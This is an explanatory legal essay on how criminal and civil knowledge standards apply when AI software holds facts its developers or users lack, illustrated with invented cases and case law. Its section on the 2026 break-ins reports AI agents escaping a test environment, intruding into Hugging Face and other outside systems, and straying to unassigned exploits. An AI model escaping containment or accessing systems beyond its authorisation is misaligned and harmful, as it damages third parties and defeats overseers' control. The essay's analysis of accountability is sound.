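# Legal knowledge standards when an AI tool knows more than its user

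## What the law means by knowing, and what it means for a tool to know

Knowledge standards are legal rules that make a person's liability depend on what they knew, should have known or reasonably believed. They appear in criminal law, copyright and patent law, defamation and accident law. Some require a prosecutor or claimant to prove that the defendant was aware of a particular fact, while others require only that a careful person would have discovered it. Judges and legislators developed these rules for human beings and later extended them to partnerships and corporations, which have no single mind to examine.

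AI tools add a further difficulty, because the software can contain the decisive fact without its developer, deployer or user being aware of it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and generates new text in reply to a request. There are usually three parties: the developer, which builds the model; the deployer, which offers it in a service and is often the same company; and the user, who types the request.

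### Three cases

Three invented cases show how this happens.

A café owner asks a chatbot for an advertising jingle, and the answer repeats part of a lyric that is still under copyright. The company behind the chatbot also runs a detection tool, here a filter that compares each answer with a database of protected texts. The filter logs a probable match, called a flag. Nobody at the company reads the flag, the café owner cannot see it, and the jingle goes into the advertisement.

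A customer who needs a roof repaired asks a chatbot about a local builder by name. The chatbot outputs a false claim that the builder has a fraud conviction, and no filter checks it.

A forager describes a mushroom to a chatbot and asks whether it is safe to eat. The answer is yes. The mushroom is poisonous, and the developer had trained the model on text that included field guides describing the species correctly.

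### The ladder of fault

Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*. American law ranks these states of mind, and the usual reference for the ranking is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, drafted the Code as a template for state legislatures, and its provisions have no legal force until a state enacts them. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence.

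Purpose is the highest of the law's mental states. A person acts purposely when causing the result is that person's "conscious object". In the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates because he wants to hit him. Knowledge, the next level down, means awareness that a fact exists or, where the crime concerns a result, that the result is practically certain. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows the car will hit the pedestrian.

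These two differ more from recklessness than from each other. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who speeds past a school at the end of the day, aware that a child may step out but hoping that none will, is reckless. Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. A driver who is hunting for a dropped phone and never notices the school is negligent, because a reasonable driver would have noticed it. The Code reserves criminal negligence for a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Civil courts, which award damages instead of imposing punishment, generally require a smaller deviation. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that civil negligence law holds everyone to reasonable care, whatever they know or intend.

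Strict liability requires no fault. A manufacturer who makes a patented device without permission infringes the patent even without knowing it exists. Criminal law uses strict liability sparingly. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which enacts the Code's hierarchy of four states of mind, requires one of them for a felony or misdemeanour conviction, but a person can be guilty of a minor violation without any.

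Two of the Code's rules on states of mind matter for AI. Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of knowledge is enough where the law requires recklessness. And where a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough to convict. Under the Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence, a court also judges a person's conduct in light of the "circumstances known to him", so a fact that only the software holds does not by itself make the user's conduct worse.

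The Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows how much the required mental state can matter. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including some in which he imagined her death. A jury convicted him under a rule that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court set the judgment aside because the state had to show at least recklessness, meaning that he was aware that others could take his words as threats and sent them anyway. The Court reasoned that people who fear punishment for an honest misjudgment will also hold back lawful speech. Everyone in the case agreed that a speaker must at least know what the message contains. The Court gave the example of a person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that the letter inside is threatening, and who is not liable for the threat.

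### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and willful blindness

Actual knowledge is a person's own awareness of a fact, which the carrier of the envelope lacks. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who had reason to know or should have known. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction to decide a pensions case, *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020).

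Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, and the company's retirement plans put part of his savings into hedge funds and other unconventional assets. In October 2015 he sued the plans' administrators for investing imprudently. Federal law gave him six years to sue, but only three from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. The administrators replied that they had told him years before, in emails pointing to documents on a benefits website, and their records showed that he had visited the site repeatedly. Sulyma testified that he did not remember reviewing the documents. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with him, holding that someone who is unaware of a fact does not actually know it, "however close at hand the fact might be". Congress had written "acquired or should have acquired" knowledge elsewhere in the same statute, and the Court would not read those words into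 a provision that lacked them.

*Sulyma* concerned one statute, and the person who had not read the record was the one suing, so it does not settle cases in which a defendant leaves its own records unread. But the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, which applies beyond that statute. The Court also allowed either side to answer a denial of knowledge by proving awareness through circumstantial evidence or by arguing willful blindness. Natalya Shnitser, analysing the decision for SCOTUSblog, noted that the circumstantial evidence could include data on how people use electronic documents. A log showing when an employee opened a flag would be one example.

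Willful blindness means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Courts treat it as actual knowledge. The leading American decision is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). SEB, a French manufacturer, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong firm. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents its fryer might infringe, but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer found none, and Pentalpha began selling.

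SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other sellers to infringe. Inducement is a form of secondary liability, which is responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed directly. Copyright has its own version, which the Supreme Court narrowed in March 2026 (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, but no direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when it heard about SEB's lawsuit against Sunbeam. The appeals court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk.

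The Supreme Court rejected that test and replaced it with two requirements. The defendant must believe it highly probable that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness requires neither, since a person can be reckless by going ahead despite a known substantial risk, even one well below a high probability. Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. It had chosen an overseas model to copy, and Justice Samuel Alito could think of no reason to hide the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

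The Model Penal Code uses a different test, which requires no act of avoidance. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, emphasized the same kind of belief, arguing that someone who thinks infringement likely but on reflection decides that there is none cannot know that there is. He also doubted that the willfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, and he objected to judges widening a statute by analogy. Nearly every federal appeals court already applied the willful blindness doctrine in criminal cases when *Global-Tech* was decided.

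For a company with an unread log, the most important question *Global-Tech* leaves uncertain is how little can count as a deliberate step. Ordering staff not to open the log would plausibly qualify. Never assigning anyone to open it looks more like the "deliberate indifference" that the Court found insufficient. The belief must also concern the specific output, and a general sense that some of a chatbot's answers copy lyrics is not a belief that this jingle very probably does.

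### Reasonable belief

Many rules excuse a person who acted on a mistaken but reasonable belief. The *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one that the person "is not reckless or negligent in holding". A defendant must meet both a subjective and an objective test. Suppose the forager serves the mushroom to a friend, who falls ill. For the subjective test, a court would ask whether he sincerely believed it was safe. If he had doubts and cooked it anyway, he fails, however respectable his source. For the objective test, the court would ask whether a reasonable person in his position could have believed the same thing based on a chatbot's answer.

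Under the Code's objective half, a belief that is only somewhat careless still counts as reasonable, because the Code defines negligence as a gross deviation from reasonable care. A civil court applying ordinary negligence would be stricter. Under either standard, the forager's position does not depend on what the software computed but did not show him. A warning on his screen would change the analysis under both halves, since he might have read it and a reasonable person would have.

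### Three senses in which a tool "knows"

People often say that a chatbot knows the capital of Peru. Ayres and Balkin start from the position that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do and are not themselves the responsible actors, so the legal question is which people should answer for them. On this view, a tool's "knowledge" matters because it shows what people could have learned and how easily. The word "knowledge" covers three different situations here.

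In the mushroom case, the fact can be drawn from the model's weights or from its training data. Weights are the numerical settings that training adjusts. A large model may have trillions of them, and an engineer cannot consult them like a reference work. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, describes the behaviour of these models as largely unexplainable at present and notes that they often respond differently to the same request. The model may therefore describe the mushroom correctly on one attempt and not on the next. The training data is easier to inspect because people can search text, but they would need some reason to search for this species. The nearest older comparison is an encyclopedia on an office shelf. Treating the developer as knowing everything in it would demand omniscience, which no ordinary version of constructive knowledge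 does. The field guides also show that the developer had the means to test the model's answers about mushrooms, which bears on whether it took reasonable care.

In the jingle case, the filter has compared a specific answer with a specific lyric and computed a signal, a probable match. But no person believes anything because a program holds a score of 95 per cent, so the signal alone satisfies neither the first requirement of *Global-Tech* nor the Code's requirement of awareness of a high probability. It still matters under objective standards, because software can act on a signal without waiting for a person. The system could have withheld the jingle or warned the café owner, and a court applying a negligence standard can ask why the company built it to do neither.

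Ayres and Balkin would make that the general approach. Where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human being, they would hold the people who design and run AI programs to a standard of reasonableness instead. They argue that subjective standards protect human liberty and keep people from becoming too timid, and that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot become timid. The weak point is that the companies running these programs can be timid and may block lawful answers to be safe. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not normally protect speech more for its listeners' sake than for its speaker's. Kennedy's objection also applies more strongly to their proposal, because a legislature that wrote "knowingly" chose that word over "negligently". The proposal fairly describes the law where statutes do not require knowledge, but where they do, it is an argument for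 changing the law.

A signal may vanish as soon as the program has used it. If the system stores the signal, a person may be able to read the record, and this sense of a tool's "knowing" comes closest to ordinary legal knowledge. The company's staff could open the match log, but the café owner could not, however careful they were. For the staff, *Sulyma* suggests that an unread entry is not actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge fits much better if a reasonable person in their position would have looked, and deciding not to open the log raises the question of willful blindness. Whether an employee's knowledge counts as the company's is a question of imputation, which means treating one person's knowledge as another's.

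| Case | The user | The company's staff | The software | Who knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingle | Unaware that the lyric is copied; cannot see the log | Unaware, but able to read the log | Computed a probable match and stored a flag | Probably only the lyric's owner, on hearing the advertisement |
| Builder | Unaware that the accusation is false | Unaware; no flag to read | Generated the accusation; computed no signal about it | The builder |
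| Mushroom | Unaware that the species is poisonous | Unaware; no flag to read | Correct description in the training data; computed no signal | Anyone who recognised the species |

Small changes of fact would raise these people's level of knowledge or fault, even if the software and its contents stayed the same. If the employee opens the log, reads the entry and recognises the lyric, the employee has actual knowledge from that moment, but not for the hours before. If the customer checks the court records, finds no conviction and repeats the story anyway, the customer knows that it is false. If the forager notices that the mushroom looks wrong and serves it anyway, he is reckless.

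## When software's information counts as a person's or a company's knowledge

An employee who opens the match log and recognises the lyric knows that the jingle copies it. A corporation has no mind of its own, so the law has to decide whose awareness counts as the corporation's. Courts developed their answers in disputes over clerks, bank tellers and insurance agents, and some of those answers fit poorly when a filter or an AI agent does the clerk's job.

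### Imputation, and why it stops at software

American courts often start from section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. It treats a principal, here the company, as knowing any fact that its agent, here the employee, "knows or has reason to know", provided that the fact is material to the agent's duties. If the company employs a copyright reviewer, it knows what she reads in the log as soon as she reads it, even if she tells nobody. If a cleaner glimpses the same entry on a screen, the law does not treat the company as knowing it, because lyrics are not material to a cleaner's duties. The rule has exceptions, chiefly for an agent who is working against the principal, such as an embezzler.

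The Restatement's commentary justifies imputation by its effect on incentives. If a company could disown what its staff know, it would have a reason to keep them from reporting to their superiors. English criminal law attributes much less to a company from its employees. Under *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a company generally has only the state of mind of the people who direct it, so a branch manager's lapse did not count as the supermarket chain's. A 2023 statute extended attribution to senior managers, but only for economic crimes.

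A filter does the reviewer's work under the company's control, but it is not the company's agent, because agency is a relationship between persons. An agent agrees to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty, and a program can do neither. The Restatement's commentary therefore says that a computer program cannot be an agent and classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So a flag that no employee reads does not give the company notice.

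A program's actions raise a separate question from the information it holds. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver whose car insurance had lapsed hit a pedestrian, reported the accident to his insurance agent and then paid his premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy, backdated to before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but the appeals court held the company to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. The company's knowledge of the accident came from the human agent.

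Courts readily attribute a program's acts to the company that runs it, but they have no comparable rule for the program's information. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a filter will therefore probably detect more copying, yet may have less knowledge of it under the law.

### Adding up what employees know

Knowledge in a large company can also be spread among employees, so that no single employee has all of it. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the bank withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required a report of any cash transaction above $10,000, and the bank filed none. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the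 reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that corporations split their operations into small components and should not escape a duty by splitting up the knowledge as well.

The offence also required willfulness. For that, the court relied on evidence that particular employees had understood the duty and that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to it, rather than on the combined knowledge of different employees.

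Later courts kept that limit. *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010) concerned a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. The contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while other parts of the firm did business with companies that had a stake in the rules. The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia threw out the False Claims Act verdict for that reason. The Act punishes only knowing falsehoods, and the court reasoned that combining individually innocent facts proves at most a loose kind of constructive knowledge. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing-home resident died after her wheelchair went down the front steps. Staff had accidentally dropped from her treatment sheet the order for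 a bracelet that would have secured the doors. Massachusetts's highest court held that a company could not be found reckless by combining several employees' partial knowledge when none of them had been reckless individually.

These decisions are consistent if a court may add up the facts that employees know but someone must still have the guilty state of mind. Suppose one engineer at the chatbot company knows that requests for jingles often produce real lyrics, a second knows that the filter is usually right, and a third knows that nobody reads the filter's matches. Under *Bank of New England*, the company knows all three facts, which may be enough to show that it was careless but not that it meant to copy anything. The contents of the log don't count toward the company's knowledge, because the doctrine counts only what people know.

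### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked instead to the person who had written the software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold automatically. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine's staff cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. B2C2's program had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used default prices that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. Meanwhile, Quoine's own system was closing out other customers' positions by buying at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold ether to those customers at about ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

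Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not profit from it. Under Singapore contract law, that defence depends on what the other side knew or ought to have known about the mistake, but no person on either side had been aware of the trades as they happened. The majority therefore considered Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. It asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the default prices, and had set them to exploit such a buyer. It found that he had instead set them as protection in case market data failed, so Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed that any such trader would at once have seen a fundamental error.

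The majority tied its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had typed the prices himself, but nobody at a chatbot company types the copied lyric, and the developer's staff will almost never have had a particular output in mind. Under the majority's test, a court would therefore nearly always find no knowledge. Mance's test works for a chatbot because it depends only on how a reasonable person would see the result. But the majority's period of inquiry continues after the program is written, so a court applying *Quoine* would also consider the state of mind of a developer that learns after release what its model does and leaves it running.

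### Matches that nobody opened

Cases about police searches involving images of child sexual abuse are the closest American courts have come to deciding whether a company has "seen" what only its software detected. Google, Microsoft and other providers take files that users upload and compute a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents that works like a fingerprint. If the hash matches that of a known illegal image, the provider sends a report to a national clearing house, which passes it to the police. Often nobody at the provider has opened the file.

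The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant for a search, but it does not restrict private parties. The police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents reopen a damaged parcel in which FedEx staff had found white powder, and test the powder. But in *Walter v. United States* (1980), private employees had opened misdelivered boxes of film and read the labels, and the Court held that the FBI needed a warrant to watch the films. Courts therefore had to decide which case a hash match resembles when a detective opens a file that no one at the provider has opened.

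In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit compared a detective's opening of suspect files to the chemical test of white powder in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Microsoft's software had already matched the files to known images of child sexual abuse, so opening them merely removed any remaining doubt. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), because the match made it virtually certain that the file showed the same image a Google employee had earlier viewed and classified. Miller had not challenged the reliability of Google's matching, and the court gave weight to that.

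The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with only a general category for each, and an agent opened them and learned what they depicted. The court held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search. A Google employee had once looked at identical images, but the court held that this did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own files because those copies belonged to somebody else. The year before, a California appeals court had upheld Wilson's separate state conviction after the same search. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on the law but let the conviction stand because the police had relied on the match in good faith.

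These decisions settle what the police may do without a warrant, not what Google knew for the purpose of liability. A court could follow *Wilson* on privacy and still find that a provider had ample notice of a crime. Part of their reasoning also applies to liability, however. If a hash match leaves virtually no doubt about a file, an employee who reads the match report is aware of a high probability that the file is illegal, so she could hardly avoid the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge by not opening it. Federal reporting law supports this view, since it requires providers to report such material once they have "actual knowledge" of it, and Google was sending reports based on matches alone.

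When nobody reads the report, even *Miller* does not establish that a person knew its contents. The match in *Miller* was certain because an employee had once looked at the same image, and the program only matched a new copy to it. If the company in the jingle case bought its lyrics database ready-made, none of its employees had done the same for the lyrics. A lyric match is also much less certain than a hash match, because two songs may share a common phrase. Risk classifiers, which estimate whether a conversation is dangerous, are even less certain. The more a detection tool relies on guessing, the less a court should infer from the fact that someone read its flag.

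### Objective standards or functional mental states

Imputation, collective knowledge and the programmer's intentions all depend on some human having been aware of something. Ayres and Balkin would drop that requirement. They would treat an AI program as similar to an agent without a mind, and hold the people behind it responsible on the grounds that already make principals liable for human agents. The grounds they list are acting on the principal's behalf, careless training or supervision, and hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for others. Where a rule requires intent, the law would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In their view, nobody should owe a lighter duty of care because they used a machine instead of a human agent.

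Under that last principle, the company would answer for the filter's unread log as it would for a reviewer who never opened it. The proposal also improves on the more obvious fix, which is to treat the filter as an agent and impute its flags to the company as actual knowledge. Under that rule, a company would be treated as knowing about every match the moment its filter made one, before anyone could act on it, while a rival that ran no filter would be treated as knowing nothing. Under a reasonableness standard, the rival could be faulted for not installing a filter.

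A rival school would give the program's own states more weight. In *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer distinguish the conscious side of a mental state (what it is like to have it) from its functional side (the role it plays in producing behaviour). They argue that a legal rule may need only the functional side, depending on the rule's purpose. In the functional sense, a program knows a fact if it holds the fact and uses it to guide what it does. An AI agent that finds a password, works out which system it opens and then logs in would qualify. The jingle filter would qualify if it blocked the answer. The mushroom model probably would not, because whatever it retained from the field guides did not guide its reply.

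This approach has much in its favor. The law already ascribes knowledge to corporations, which are not conscious either. Ayres and Balkin also limited their premise to the programs of 2024, and the description "without intentions" fits an agent that plans many steps towards a goal less well than a chatbot that writes jingles. An inquiry into functional states can distinguish an agent that strays into an open system from one that breaks into a secured one, and a jury would want to know about that difference.

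Its weak point is the step from the program to the company. Suppose a court finds that an agent functionally knew it was breaking into a computer. The agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, so the court must attribute that knowledge to someone. If it does so automatically, it creates strict liability for a crime that requires intent. If it does so only when the company was at fault, it returns to Ayres and Balkin's question of whether the company took reasonable care. Functional states seem more useful as evidence. A record that earlier models repeatedly found ways out of their tests is a strong reason to think that a careful developer would have expected the next one to try.

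### The 2026 break-ins

Real cases of this arose in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. No one at these companies had told an agent to attack an outsider.

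*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm suggested at a Senate hearing replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts. The result, he said, would read like an indictment containing a confession. Federal law generally holds a corporation responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit, and it attributes the employee's guilty mind to the corporation. When software carries out the intrusion instead of an employee, there is no one's intent to attribute.

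The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that the accused intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors are expected to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was unauthorised. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, also quotes the FBI director, Kash Patel, who suggested that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit a crime.

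Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a possible route to liability under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who "recklessly causes damage". Running a very capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the outside world, could amount to disregarding a known risk. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. The defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally, and a company that expected its agents to stay inside the test did not intentionally access a computer outside it.

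Their two precedents are limited because both defendants intended the access and disputed the consequences, while OpenAI maintains that it never intended the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers. He did more damage than he had expected, but he had released the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars.

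Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar in that its main offences require the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Act and considers whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

#### Who knew, and when

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. On that account, no one at OpenAI knew of the break-in while OpenAI's agents were carrying it out. Anthropic's incidents resemble the jingle log even more closely. Anthropic had transcripts of its tests and found the intrusions by reading them after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Two of the three organisations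 had not noticed anything themselves. Under *Sulyma*'s ordinary meaning of knowledge, Anthropic would have been like an employee with an unopened email until someone read those transcripts.

Knowledge of the danger is easier to show. A test called ExploitGym asks models to exploit assigned weaknesses in software, and the paper introducing it, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI researchers, appeared in May. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the paper's finding that models looked for weaknesses they hadn't been assigned. One OpenAI model succeeded 210 times, 90 of them through a weakness other than the assigned one. That is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen agents straying from their instructions. It is weaker evidence that anyone expected them to leave the test environment, because the unassigned weaknesses the models found were in the target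 software, not in the environment's containment.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that the first company could say it did not know its agents would do this, but that after a third or fourth incident no company can. This is a persuasive argument for recklessness, because each disclosure makes the risk harder to overlook. It is a weaker argument for knowledge, because criminal courts have long been reluctant to infer knowledge of a specific harm from awareness that some such harm is likely. A contractor on a huge tunnel may be almost certain that some worker will die, but courts do not treat him as knowingly killing whoever does. Similarly, a developer who knows that some agent may escape somewhere does not necessarily know about a particular intrusion into a particular computer.

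Just Security compares three American cases in which prosecutors had mixed results with known dangers. Ford went on trial for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, and the jury acquitted the company although prosecutors argued that executives had known of the design flaw. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. Marjorie Knoller was convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs or escaped control in about thirty earlier incidents, and Knoller knew she was not strong enough to hold them. She had seen her dogs misbehave, and the nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a set of incident reports that its managers have read.

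#### AB 316 and the civil suits

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation and foreseeability.

The law stops a company from blaming its software as though it were a separate party, roughly as *Bockhorst* did for insurance computers half a century earlier, but it does not establish the company's state of mind. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit filed in September by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit. The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and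 without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access. The nonprofit cites section 1714.46 to answer the argument that the agents did the hacking. Even if that works, it must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which gives OpenAI a further argument, because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

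California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that avoid most of this. His suit of 16 November does not depend on proving that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. It alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition statute bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts do not generally require proof of intent under it. Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community shares, and the courts have looked at whether the defendant knew of the hazard it was creating. In the state's litigation against makers of lead paint, for example, no one had to show that a manufacturer knew which child would swallow the paint.

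Foreseeability is therefore central to the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the ground that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The relevant knowledge is about the models, safeguards and test environment, all of which OpenAI's staff had direct access to in June. The complaint also alleges that the company's assurances about secure testing misled the public. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports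 OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to selective enforcement, but OpenAI is also conceding that the problem is common.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. The number would be strong evidence of foreseeability if OpenAI's staff knew of many such incidents before July, but much weaker evidence if they found most of them afterwards in old records. A late discovery would instead raise the question of why nobody had read the records sooner.

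The complaint's account of the weeks before the attack also leaves that open. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. If an employee whose job included watching the tests saw such a sign and ignored it, section 5.03 would impute that employee's knowledge to OpenAI. A sign that everyone missed supports only the claim that OpenAI should have known. A criminal charge of knowing access would probably fail if everyone missed the signs. It might also fail if an employee ignored them but knew only of an escape, not of the attack on Hugging Face. The state's civil claims can proceed in either case.

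## The user who did not know: innocent mistake, reasonable reliance and ignored warnings

OpenAI's staff could at least read the records of their own tests, but an ordinary user sees only the answer on the screen. A court will therefore ask what the user believed and, for some offences, whether the user had good reason to believe it.

### Mistakes of fact

A mistake about a fact excuses a user when it means he lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle in Harold Staples's home that could fire automatically because someone had altered its parts. Federal law classes such a rifle as a machine gun and makes possessing an unregistered one a felony. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically in his hands. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made it a machine gun. A café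 owner charged with a crime that requires knowledge of copying could similarly argue that she believed the chatbot's lyric was original.

How good a reason the user needs for a mistaken belief depends on the offence. Under the Model Penal Code, an honest mistake defeats a charge that requires knowledge even if the mistake was foolish, although a jury is less likely to believe that someone made a very foolish one. Where negligence is enough for guilt, a mistake is a defence only if a reasonably careful person might have made it. English courts also accept honest but unreasonable mistakes for most serious crimes, though since 2003 Parliament has required a defendant's belief in sexual consent to be reasonable.

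The forager's sincere belief would not be a defence if his friend died and a prosecutor charged him with criminally negligent homicide. The jury would have to decide whether trusting one unverified answer was a gross deviation from reasonable care. A defendant charged with a strict liability offence cannot even argue that his reliance was reasonable. Suppose an identification app labels a protected duck as a species in season, and a hunter shoots it. American courts convict hunters of the misdemeanour of killing a protected bird without proof that they recognised the species. At most, the app's error might persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to impose a smaller fine.

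### "The AI told me it was lawful"

A hunter who identifies the duck correctly but trusts a chatbot's wrong answer about whether he may shoot it has made a mistake about the law, which courts do not ordinarily excuse. The main exception is a crime that requires willfulness, which Just Security defines as acting with the intent to do something the law forbids. Copyright, export control and tax law all include such crimes. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by anti-tax activists, and testified that he did not believe wages were income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a person who sincerely misunderstands the tax code does not act willfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable, though a second jury then convicted Cheek. A taxpayer who believed a chatbot's wrong account of the code could make the same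 argument, with the same risk that a jury would not believe it.

For other crimes, American courts excuse reliance on advice only when the advice came from particular people. The table gives the conditions in two model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states: *5.4 Entrapment by Estoppel Defense* and *4.11 Advice of Counsel*.

| Defence | Condition | Could a general-purpose chatbot's answer meet it? |
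|---|---|---|
| Official statement | The adviser was a federal official or authorised agent with power to give the advice | No |
| | The adviser knew all the relevant historical facts | Perhaps, if the user typed them in |
| | The adviser affirmatively said that the conduct was permissible | Yes, unless the answer was hedged |
| | The defendant relied on the advice | Yes, and the chat log may help to prove it |
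| | The reliance was reasonable | Doubtful, especially if the service warns of errors |
| Lawyer's advice | The defendant first disclosed all material facts to an attorney | No, although the disclosure itself could be complete |
| | The attorney advised on the specific course of conduct | The answer could be specific enough, but no attorney gave it |
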